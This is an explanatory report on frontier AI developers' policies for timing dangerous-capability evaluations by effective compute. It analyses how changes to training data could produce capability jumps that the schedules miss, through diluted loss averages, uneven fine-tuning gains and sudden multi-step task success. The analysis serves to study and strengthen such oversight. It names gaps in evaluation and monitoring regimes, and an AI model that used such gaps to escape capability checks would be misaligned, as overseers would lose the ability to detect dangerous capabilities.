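# Can Dangerous-Capability Tests Scheduled by Effective Compute Catch Jumps Caused by Training Data?

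## How testing by effective compute works and what it assumes

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or give serious help to someone trying to cause it. The companies that train the most capable models run these tests on their own systems, usually before release. Since 2023, many of them have also published policies that set out when they test and what they will do if a model does alarmingly well. METR, the evaluation group that first proposed such policies, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

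Three of the early policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scheduled dangerous-capability tests by "effective compute", the amount of computation a fixed baseline recipe would need to match a model's performance. If a new training method needs half the computation to reach the same performance, a model trained with it has twice the effective compute of one trained with the old method on the same amount of computation. Each company planned a new round of tests every time effective compute grew by a chosen factor (2, 4 or 6, depending on the company).

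The plan works if no dangerous capability increases much while effective compute grows by that factor. Training data is one reason to doubt this, because a developer can change it, sometimes late in training and at little cost, and the change might greatly improve one skill. Whether a schedule would catch such a jump depends on how companies train and test their models and on exactly what they promised.

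### Training, checkpoints and loss

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model goes through trillions of words of text and code, predicting each piece from what came before. After every batch of text, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The standard measure of prediction error is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and developers measure it on text kept out of training.

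The data mixture is the proportions of web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources in the training text. Towards the end of pretraining, in a stage called mid-training, developers often lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and shift the mixture to selected, higher-quality material. In post-training, they fine-tune the model on examples of the desired behavior and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever earned a good score. Throughout, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Anyone with a checkpoint can run it, test it or train it further.

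Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of training text, so doubling both roughly quadruples the compute.

### Thresholds, and why developers test at intervals

A test result means little without a capability threshold, the level of capability at which a developer has said a model needs stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one of the biological levels if it can significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and one of the cyber levels if it can fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with limited security. Anthropic (2023) modeled its scheme on the safety levels of biology laboratories. A model would need the third level of protection if access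 to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a list of tasks that test for early ability to replicate itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) grades four areas of risk from low to critical.

Ideally, a developer would check these thresholds continuously, but a serious evaluation is slow. A released chatbot may refuse questions about pathogens that it could answer well, so testers have to get past the refusals. They also have to supply the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that bring out the model's best performance. If testers skimp on this work, called elicitation, the model looks safer than it is. Before a third-level model is released, experts would red-team it by trying to extract dangerous help. Anthropic expected this to require many dozens of hours per subject from world-class specialists,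 and possibly controlled experiments comparing people with and without the model. Testing several subjects would therefore take weeks of skilled work.

Anthropic's experience suggests that even three months between rounds was tight. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, included in a log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that the delay had improved the elicitation. Some tests had still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps before answering or taking the best of several attempts. To avoid rushed work, the company lengthened the interval to six months.

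A single evaluation before release is not enough, because some of the danger arises earlier. METR noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that merely possessing a hazardous model creates a risk if the developer's security cannot stop someone from stealing the weights. Even an unfinished model can be useful to a thief, because fine-tuning can restore or add considerable capability. Anthropic therefore counted a model as dangerous if it was dangerous at any stage of training, or could become so with further work costing less than 1% of the training budget. It added that safety training offers almost no protection against theft, since someone with the weights could almost certainly remove it within the same 1%.

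Companies also use new models internally before selling them, or without selling them at all. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would start waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Such a rule makes sense only if internal use could otherwise begin soon after training ended.

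So developers need tests during development and cannot afford to run them continuously. An interval is the compromise.

### The three original schedules

| Developer and date | Growth in effective compute | Other triggers | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | Every three months | 6x |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x | A major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure |
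| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | 6x, or three months of fine-tuning |

If effective compute grew a hundredfold, the 2x rule would trigger six rounds of tests, the 4x rule three and the 6x rule two. None of the companies explained why it had chosen its number. Google DeepMind did say that its 6x threshold corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, which is what one would expect if the amount of training text grows in proportion to the size of the model.

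Anthropic's promise was also firmer than Google DeepMind's. Anthropic said it would run the tests, even partway through a training run if the 4x mark fell there, whereas Google DeepMind wrote only that it was "aiming" for its interval. The 4x mark can fall mid-run because companies train models in distinct sizes. If the next model uses ten times the effective compute of the last, it passes the mark during training, and testers have to fine-tune an unfinished checkpoint as best they can.

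OpenAI made the broadest promise, which was to evaluate as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability before, during and after training. The 2x rule was one instance of this. OpenAI would test base models with carefully written prompts, as well as versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. Taken literally, the general promise covers jumps caused by data, but it is circular as a trigger because a company can't know that a capability has changed until it measures it. A company could put only the 2x rule and the breakthrough clause in a calendar or training script, and it isn't obvious that anyone would consider a new data mixture an "algorithmic breakthrough".

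The three-month clauses cover capability gains that Anthropic knew its effective-compute measure could not track well. Fine-tuning methods, prompting and tools improve between training runs, and they can make an existing model more capable with hardly any new training compute. In its later policy, which METR reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic explained that it counted these gains in calendar time because it had no metric that would estimate them more precisely.

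OpenAI did not define effective compute. Anthropic described it as roughly the compute that a model would have required without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and proposed to track it through measures such as loss on a test set. Google described a single metric that uses scaling laws (fitted curves that relate performance to the resources used in training) to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. Google's metric accounts for what the dataset contains only to the extent that better data counts as algorithmic progress.

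### The safety buffer

With a schedule alone, companies would learn that a model had crossed a threshold only afterward, so they designed their tests to warn them earlier. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "early warning evaluations" that would alert Google DeepMind when a model was approaching a critical level. The company would run them often enough to have notice before the model reached that level.

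A footnote in the framework defines early warning evaluations more exactly, as tests that Google DeepMind is confident a model will pass before it comes within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level. Passing is therefore the bad outcome, and the tests have to be easier than the harm they stand in for. If the critical level is the ability to guide a novice through an entire attack, an early warning test might check whether the model can answer hard factual questions about the steps, or complete some of them in isolation. A model that fails the easier test should still be at least one full interval away from the critical level, so it can go on training until the next round.

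Anthropic made its buffer (6x) larger than its testing interval (4x) so that training could continue while the evaluations ran. A model that fell just short of triggering the alarm in one round would have at most 4x more effective compute by the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 before it reached the end of the buffer. Anthropic expected that higher levels of risk might require tests every 2x, or a wider buffer to account for the pace of post-training improvement.

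Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on the buffer to trigger a response before a model reached the threshold. If a test raised the alarm, the company would continue training only if the next level of security was already in place. Otherwise it would pause and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests; if the model was in fact close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. The policy also included a procedure in case a model had already passed the threshold during training. The company would immediately lock down the weights, have its chief executive and head of security decide whether to delete them, and then revise the policy, for example by testing more often.

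The buffer is measured in effective compute, but the danger depends on what the model can do. A claim that a test leaves a 6x margin is therefore a forecast that a model that just passes the test would need six times the effective compute to reach the threshold. An accurate forecast requires knowing how fast the particular capability improves with effective compute. Anthropic conceded in its October 2024 review that it did not know this with any confidence. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the 6x buffer and had relied instead on empirical observations and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

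### The assumption in three parts

That remark comes close to stating the premise of the approach. The premise can be split into three claims, and a change in training data can undermine each in a different way, with different consequences.

1. Effective compute captures whatever drives the dangerous capability.
2. The capability rises gradually as effective compute grows.
3. The safety buffer is larger than the rise that can occur between two tests.

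The South Korean company Naver gave a simple argument for the first claim when it adopted its own sixfold rule. As METR's comparison quotes it, the performance of AI systems usually increases with their size, so the amount of computing can serve as an indicator of capability. This is reasonable for performance in general, but a threshold concerns one narrow kind of performance. If a developer added a large collection of microbiology papers to the training data, the model's loss on microbiology text might fall by a fifth. If such text made up about 1% of the test set used to measure loss, overall loss would fall by only about 0.2%. Effective compute would barely change, and no test would be due, however much better the model had become at microbiology. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that capabilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate, and used this as a reason to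 act on each category of risk separately. However, it did not give each category its own measure of growth, and the 2x trigger remained a single number for the whole model.

The second claim can fail even if the measure works. Many harmful projects are chains of steps, and a model that can help with all but one step may be of little practical use to an attacker. If new data supplies the missing step, the model's usefulness can go from low to high over a short stretch of training, while loss and effective compute change gradually, as before. This is easier to imagine with mid-training, which concentrates selected material in a short final phase. Checkpoints from just before and just after that phase are close together in compute but may have learned from very different text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in its part on misaligned models, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities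 and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

The third claim can fail even if capability rises smoothly. Developers calibrate a buffer on models they have already tested, so it depends on the data those models were trained on. If a model needed 6x more effective compute to get from the early warning to the threshold under the old data mixture, a new mixture with more relevant text might cut that to 2x. The capability would rise more steeply, but the testing interval would still be 4x. A model could then fall short of the early warning in one round of testing and pass the threshold well before the next.

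The first of these failures is probably the worst, because if effective compute does not register the change, the compute rule never triggers a test. Some companies also had a three-month clause, but three months is ample time for the model to be used internally or stolen. If the buffer is too small, or capability rises suddenly, the next scheduled test still takes place, so the developer learns of the problem late but can then lock down the weights. A sudden rise small enough to fit inside the buffer does no harm. A data change that improves the model generally should show up in loss and so bring the next test forward, as the schedule's designers intended. The hard cases are changes that help a dangerous skill much more than they help everything else.

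Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since stopped scheduling tests by fixed multiples of effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on risk reports every three to six months and on extra analyses of markedly more capable models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on alert thresholds and checks for material changes in capability. The three-part assumption now matters for judging whether these replacements would detect a jump that the old schedules might have missed, and for judging any proposal to bring the multiples back. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for such a proposal because it lists training compute among the possible triggers for lighter tests.

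## How effective compute is measured and where training data enters

The first of the three claims, that effective compute captures whatever drives a dangerous capability, depends on how developers calculate effective compute. The fullest published definition is in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under this definition, a pretrained model represents a K-fold increase in effective compute if it improves on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining by measuring performance on a weighted set of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method "an open research question" and said it might later switch to another measure with a similar aim.

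In 2024, Google roughly equated a 6x increase in effective compute with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This conversion works only if the whole increase comes from computing power. If the increase came from better training data instead, the model would be no larger than before.

Neither company's definition includes a formula, but both rest on scaling laws, and a formula follows from those.

### From loss to effective compute

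The simplest scaling law is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss on some fixed test text and C is training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited compute because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that the developer fits to a series of models trained with the baseline recipe. The part that training can still remove, L − E, is the reducible loss.

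Suppose a new model's reducible loss is a fraction r of the old model's. To match it, the baseline recipe would need K times the old compute, where A·(KC)^(−α) = r·A·C^(−α). The A and C cancel, which leaves K^(−α) = r, or

K = r^(−1/α)

With an illustrative α of 0.15, a 4x increase in effective compute means reducible loss has fallen by about 19%. Because α is small, a modest improvement in loss corresponds to a large multiple of effective compute, and the estimated multiple is sensitive to the value of α.

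| Increase in effective compute | Fall in reducible loss, α = 0.15 | Fall in reducible loss, α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10% | 7% |
| 4x | 19% | 13% |
| 6x | 24% | 16% |

Both exponents are realistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites one influential study that found 0.154 and another that found 0.092 to 0.106 with different training data and a different tokenizer. A developer who measured a 13% fall would count it as a 4x increase in effective compute with the lower exponent in the table, but only 2.5x with the higher one. If tests were scheduled at every 4x increase, the choice of exponent would decide whether one was due.

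K also depends on the irreducible loss, E. If loss falls from 2.5 to 2.4 and α is 0.15, K is about 3.4 when E is 1.9 but only 2.4 when E is 1.7. A developer who changed E would also refit α, which would offset part of the difference. E is hard to estimate, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, mostly left it out of their fits because their data determined it so poorly.

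The constants E, A and α all depend on the training data, because they describe one recipe, including its data mixture, on one test text. When a developer changes the mixture, the new model no longer lies on the fitted curve. The formula finds the point on the old curve with the same loss as the new model, so better data counts as extra compute. The companies intended this, but it requires someone to measure the loss on text where the improvement would be visible.

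### Counting inputs

A developer can calculate effective compute by multiplying inputs instead of measuring it. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gives the usual formula: effective compute equals training compute times an efficiency gain. The developer knows the training compute from its own records but has to estimate the gain.

Such a gain is called a compute-equivalent gain. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare the performance of two models trained with the same compute C, one with the new technique and one without it. They then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C, so a technique that improves performance as much as five times the compute would has a gain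 of 5.

Anthropic has used input accounting to describe the pace of progress, but not to trigger tests. In 2025, it estimated that frontier training compute had grown 4.2x a year, that algorithmic efficiency had contributed another 2.8x, and that post-training had contributed an informally estimated 3x. Multiplied together, these make about 35x a year. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research was two years of such progress in one year, which it rounded to 1,000x. The July 2026 version of its policy uses a simpler example in which compute and algorithms each contribute 3x, so a normal year brings 9x and a year at double the pace brings 81x.

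Neither calculation has a separate factor for data. Improvements in data are included in the efficiency factor, which does not reflect a change at one company until somebody estimates it again. For example, suppose a developer trains two models three months apart with the same FLOP, and adds a large collection of biology papers to the second model's training data. With efficiency growing at 2.8x a year, input accounting gives the second model about 1.3x the effective compute of the first, the same as if the data had not changed.

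Ho and colleagues' formula has the same property, because it defines "effective data" as the amount of training text multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year. This is sensible for studying long-run trends across hundreds of models. But a company that used the formula to trigger tests would be treating every dataset assembled in the same month as equally good.

Synthetic data can also make effective compute misleading, because when a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the usual count includes only the smaller model's training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger "teacher" model, which kept 97% of the teacher's capability with 3% of its training compute. A measure based on FLOP would place DistilBERT far behind its teacher. This matters less if the developer has already tested the teacher, because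 simple imitation rarely produces a better model. It matters more if the teacher came from another company, or if the developer combined text from several teachers with new material.

### How much of the efficiency gain comes from data

Input accounting would work better if researchers knew how quickly data was improving. For some years the standard estimate came from Ho and colleagues, and Anthropic took its 2.8x from Epoch AI's summary of their study. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on old, widely used test texts, and fitted a scaling law that allowed for efficiency improving over time. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the gains from better methods were equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew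 about a million-fold.

But the method could not separate better data from more efficient use of data. If a newer model needed half as much text to reach the same loss, the text might have been better or the algorithm might have learned more from it. The paper acknowledged this, and warned that its model gave no reliable figures for short periods or single innovations, the kind a testing schedule needs.

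Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000x gain by adding up the effects of individual innovations. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and found that most gave a gain of less than 2x, and all of them together less than 10x. Most of the remaining gain came from two changes whose value grows with scale: the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the design behind modern language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, the gains they counted came to 3,360x. Better data selection might explain some of the remaining 6.5x gap, but they ran no experiments on data. They judged from other people's work that most older web datasets were within 3x of one another in efficiency, though the makers of one newer dataset had claimed 10x.

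These results pose a problem for effective compute because they show that K depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that use a mixture-of-experts design, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary transformers. So a model might be past the 4x mark on one baseline and short of it on another, and a company that updated its baseline could change when its next test is due without changing the model.

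Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effect of data directly. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models from scratch using different combinations of recipe and dataset, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to multiplying it by only 3.7.

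This is the best public evidence that data has been the larger part of "algorithmic progress" in pretraining, but the models were tiny. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, which is ten million times the largest compute budget in the experiment. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both good and bad text. Most of their datasets were also different selections from the same web crawl. They did not test synthetic text or new material written by experts, which a company would be more likely to use to improve a particular skill.

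The experiment also casts doubt on multiplying separately measured gains. The two gains multiply to about 44x, but moving from the 2019 recipe and dataset to the 2025 pair brought 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall for changes in model design, where the individual gains multiplied to 21.7x but the combined gain was 7.9x. An input account that multiplies separate estimates may therefore be too high. Overestimating is safer than underestimating because it leads to earlier tests, but it does not protect against a narrow jump that the account omits.

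In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about data, arguing from experience in the field that few recent improvements with a massive impact were truly algorithmic. Millidge's main exceptions are mid-training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, both of which depend heavily on their datasets. Millidge also argues that analyses based on FLOP miss the effect of better data.

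Progress differs between companies as well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides benchmark gains into extra compute, progress shared across the industry and advantages specific to one company. The training compute of the smallest models to reach a fixed benchmark score fell roughly fifty-fold, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. Shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to that reduction. An industry average would therefore be a poor estimate of progress at a company with unusually good private data.

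The headline figures can look reassuringly consistent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, from different sources, that all fall between about 3x and 4x a year. Epoch AI's wider collection runs from 1.1x to 300x. The essay's author, Anson Ho, who was also the first author of the 2024 study, now guesses 10x a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and thinks that much of it may be better data. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed the same number to study whether AI research could accelerate itself, and found that published estimates disagreed by an order of magnitude. (Tadepalli uses "effective compute" in a different sense, for the research labor that a stock of computers can supply.)

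Uncertainty on this scale makes input accounting almost useless for timing tests. If a company held its training compute constant for six months, its effective compute would grow by 1.4x if efficiency improved at 2x a year, and by about 7x if it improved at 50x a year. The company could not tell whether it had passed a 4x mark, and would have to measure its own models to narrow the range.

### Measuring performance

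In performance accounting, the developer runs the model on a fixed set of tests and reads K off the baseline's scaling curve. The developer doesn't have to guess an efficiency factor, and if new data has made the model better at the material in the tests, K rises the next time they are run. Anthropic's 2025 trigger was of this kind. It required a full assessment when a model became notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which the company defined as an increase of 4x or more in effective compute.

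Anthropic applied the trigger when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that the model was less than 4x above Claude Opus 4 and that six months of post-training improvements had not accumulated. Anthropic's policy therefore required no new evaluations, although the company ran automated ones voluntarily. The compliance statement gives no figure for effective compute, so readers could not tell whether the model was at 1.2x, well below the threshold, or at 3.8x, where the choice of exponent might determine whether it crossed 4x.

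Data is a harder problem for performance accounting, because loss depends on how closely the test text resembles the training text. A model trained on clean textbooks may predict messy web pages worse than its predecessor and still answer more questions correctly. K would fall if the test set consisted of web pages. Gundlach and colleagues give this as a reason why performance is hard to compare between datasets, and Patel and Han scored their models on benchmarks instead of loss to avoid this problem. But benchmarks are noisier, and the two measures can rank models differently. At 10^19 FLOP, one newer model recipe in Patel and Han's experiment had a lower loss on held-out educational web text than the 2019 recipe but scored worse on the benchmarks.

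A company could use loss on fixed text and benchmark scores together, and look more closely when they disagree. But it would still have to decide which subjects to include and how much weight to give each.

### The averaging problem

Suppose a developer adds a large amount of virology to its training data. Reducible loss falls by 30% on virology text, but by only 2% on the weighted aggregate that the developer uses to track effective compute. With α at 0.15, the formula gives these results:

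- On virology text, K = 0.70^(−1/0.15), or about 11x.
- On the aggregate, K = 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.14x.

In the one domain that matters for a biological threshold, the model's gain exceeds both a 4x testing interval and a 6x buffer. The measure that triggers tests has grown just 1.14x, which would set off a 4x trigger only if other improvements since the last assessment had already brought the total to about 3.5x.

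These figures are illustrative, and an 11x improvement in virology loss need not make a model 11 times more useful to an attacker. If every domain starts with the same reducible loss and only virology improves, the 2% figure implies that virology has a weight of about 7%. Even if the model then had no reducible virology loss left, the aggregate would rise by only about 1.6x. For the original 30% improvement to trigger a test by itself, virology would need more than 60% of the total weight. Evaluators have several dangerous subjects to watch, and no set of weights can give each of them that much.

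Anthropic's plan to weight the aggregate toward coding and science would help, because virology makes up more of a science collection than of ordinary web text. But a science collection still covers many subjects, so averaging over it would still dilute a change in virology. A developer could remove this dilution by calculating K separately for each dangerous domain. That would produce many more numbers, each based on less text, and any of them could lead to a false alarm.

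Something like this dilution happened in Patel and Han's experiment. One of their datasets, the Pile, draws on 22 sources, including medical papers, scientific preprints, legal opinions and computer code. Models trained on it did much worse on the general benchmarks than models trained on the 2019 dataset of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han suggest that little of what a model learns from specialized text carries over to multiple-choice questions about everyday English prose. They did not test whether the Pile models were better at medicine or code, and their estimate for the Pile involved some extrapolation. Still, a developer who tracked effective compute with those benchmarks would have recorded the addition of large amounts of biomedical text as a decrease.

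The gap between general and specialized performance may also grow as models improve. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers removed some or all of the training examples for a particular skill, such as statements of countries' capitals. General progress made up for part of the missing data, but the remaining deficit grew as the models improved. As background loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8, the deficit grew by 0.22 in log-odds for models trained on 30% of the examples, and by 1.39, a fourfold change in odds, for models trained on none. If the same holds for dangerous subjects, adding specialist text that a company had left out of its training data would improve a strong model's performance on those subjects more than a weak model's, and a domain's past relationship with general performance would be a poor guide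 to the effect of adding the text.

The same research found that removing examples had a stable effect across model sizes, which helps somewhat with measurement. The researchers calibrated this effect on web-text models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, then predicted with small errors when six skills would appear in 7-billion-parameter models. Before a large training run, a developer might use a similar method to estimate how much a new dataset would improve performance in one domain.

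Anthropic also used effective compute to decide whether it could train new models, not just when to test them. If a model required stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic would not train another model with comparable or greater capabilities until it had added that security. It defined "comparable or greater" as 1x or more in effective compute. A model at 0.9x would fall below this threshold, but it could still be more dangerous than the first if it was trained on much more biology data.

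### Why Anthropic counted post-training by the calendar

Fine-tuning makes these problems worse because it uses little compute and often targets one kind of task. Davidson and colleagues calculated compute-equivalent gains for more than a dozen ways of improving a finished model. Most improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 5x would, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. One example that used more was fine-tuning a large model on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. It added about 10% to the original compute, which a plain FLOP count would record as 1.1x, but the compute-equivalent gain was about 5x on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67x on mathematics benchmarks.

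The paper calculates these gains from other people's published results and expresses little confidence in any single one. Many are lower bounds because they come from cases where an improved model beat a larger model without the improvement. The paper also cautions that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. In the most extreme case, training a model to follow instructions using human examples and preferences was worth more than 3,900 times the compute on instruction following and nothing on many other language benchmarks, so no single factor could represent it in an account of effective compute.

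Such uneven gains help explain why Anthropic tracked post-training by elapsed time. Its 2025 policy required a full assessment after six months of post-training improvements, and Anthropic said it was still looking for a way to include them in an overall metric.

A date is easy to check but doesn't measure how much a model has changed. Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year implies that six months of post-training is worth about 1.7x. That may be reasonable as an average over many tasks, but for a single skill, the mathematics example was worth about forty times as much. Under the 2025 policy's calendar rule, a company that fine-tuned a model on a powerful new dataset the day after a full assessment could have waited six months for the next one. Automated tests might have caught the change sooner if they covered the right subject. Otherwise, an earlier assessment depended on Anthropic's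 Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, who could order one at any time but was not instructed to do so when the training data changed.

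## Whether capability rises smoothly with effective compute

Even if a company could measure effective compute perfectly, scheduling tests by it would work only if each dangerous capability rose gradually as effective compute grew. These capabilities include breaking into a network and guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Loss falls smoothly with training compute, which is why scaling laws work, and a model's average score over many tasks also tends to rise smoothly from one generation to the next. Neither trend shows that each dangerous capability rises smoothly, because individual capabilities can change suddenly even when the average doesn't.

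### The emergence dispute

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous capabilities behave this way, a model could show no sign of them on any early warning test in one round and be past the threshold by the next.

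Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Under exact-match scoring, for example, a model that adds two long numbers scores zero unless every digit is right. If its accuracy on single digits climbs steadily, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Many of the jumps became gradual curves under scoring that gave partial credit.

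*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) defended part of the original claim. It compared models by pretraining loss instead of size, and found that models with the same loss did equally well on various tasks if they shared the same training text, tokenizer and architecture. On some tasks, however, performance rose sharply only after loss fell below a particular level, even under continuous metrics. A schedule based on loss would at least track models as they approached such a level, but it is hard to tell where the level is from models that haven't reached it.

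Some jumps also remain under better scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, mentions cases in which training runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two groups, even though the curve for all the runs together is gradual. A researcher who averages over many small runs would see steady progress and could miss the split. A company usually trains its largest model only once, and that model might land in either group.

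Some jumps in capability that look like effects of scale are partly effects of training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines models trained on the kind of task that appears in a test. Such training need not include the test questions, but it makes models that received different amounts of it hard to compare. The more of it the models had, the less sudden their improvement with scale appeared. A smaller model may already have much of the knowledge a test requires but fail because the format is unfamiliar, in which case a little fine-tuning would bring out the ability at a smaller scale.

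*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) illustrates how much the test format can matter. The researchers tested a language model's checkpoints on a set of facts in several formats. The model could complete sentences and fill in blanks after 70,000 training steps, and it could answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. Negated multiple-choice questions took 868,000 steps, and the model could judge whether a statement was true only in a later, long-context stage of pretraining. If every step uses the same compute, negated multiple choice took more than 12 times as much compute as sentence completion, a wider gap than any of the companies' testing intervals. An evaluator who relied on the harder format could conclude that a model lacked knowledge it had been able to express for several rounds of testing.

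### Success at a whole task

Partial credit helps researchers forecast progress, but some thresholds, such as Google DeepMind's original cyber level for fully automated attacks, depend on finishing the whole task. For these thresholds, all-or-nothing scoring accurately describes the danger, so the mirage argument is less reassuring than it first seems.

If a model must get all 50 steps of an attack right, and it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the attack with probability *p*^50.

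| Success rate per step | Success on a 5-step portion | Success on the 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.92 | 66% | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 0.96 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% |

When the success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.98, success on the whole task rises about seventyfold. Someone who looked only at the last column would report a sudden new ability, although the model had become eight percentage points more reliable at each step.

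The five-step column shows why early warning tests can work. At a per-step rate of 0.90, a model completes most five-step portions of the attack but completes the whole attack only about once in 200 attempts. A company that set its warning threshold at 60% on these short portions would have notice well before the whole attack became feasible.

How much warning testers get depends on how quickly a model improves at the individual steps of a task. Suppose that every 4x increase in effective compute halves the error rate per step. This is fast, since with the exponents in use for loss, a 4x increase removes less than a fifth of the reducible loss. Starting from a 10% error rate per step, success on the whole task would rise from 0.5% to 8%, then 28%, then 53%, over three testing intervals. The curve would look steep on a graph, but testers working at 4x intervals would see the intermediate results.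 A data change that improved the steps directly could raise success from 0.5% to 53% between two rounds of testing.

The independence assumption is crude. Models that check their work can recover from mistakes, so the formula probably understates their success on long tasks. The formula also treats all the steps as equally hard, which matters more for jumps caused by training data. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at 49 of the steps and 1% of the time at the other. Its average success rate per step is 97%, but it completes the attack only 0.6% of the time. If new training data raises its success rate on the hard step to 90%, the average rises to 99% and success on the whole attack rises to 55%. An early warning test made of the easier steps would show no change. To catch the jump, evaluators would have to know which step the model usually failed and test it separately.

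### Predicting task scores from loss

A safety buffer measured in effective compute depends on a forecast in two stages. The company predicts how loss will fall as compute grows, and then how the score on a dangerous task will change as loss falls. Scaling laws handle the first stage well. For the second, researchers fit a curve to smaller models and extend it. In the best case the curve has a simple form,

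y = a·e^(c·x) + b

where y is the task score, x is the loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are constants. Once the researchers have transformed the loss in this way, the scores lie on a straight line.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this best case occurs. They took 46 well-known tasks from an earlier study and sorted them by how models' scores changed with scale. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

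Only the breakthroughs resemble the jumps in the emergence dispute, so the result doesn't mean that 61% of abilities appear suddenly. The other irregular shapes still make it hard to set a buffer, because a company that can't find a trend can't tell how much effective compute separates its early warning from the threshold.

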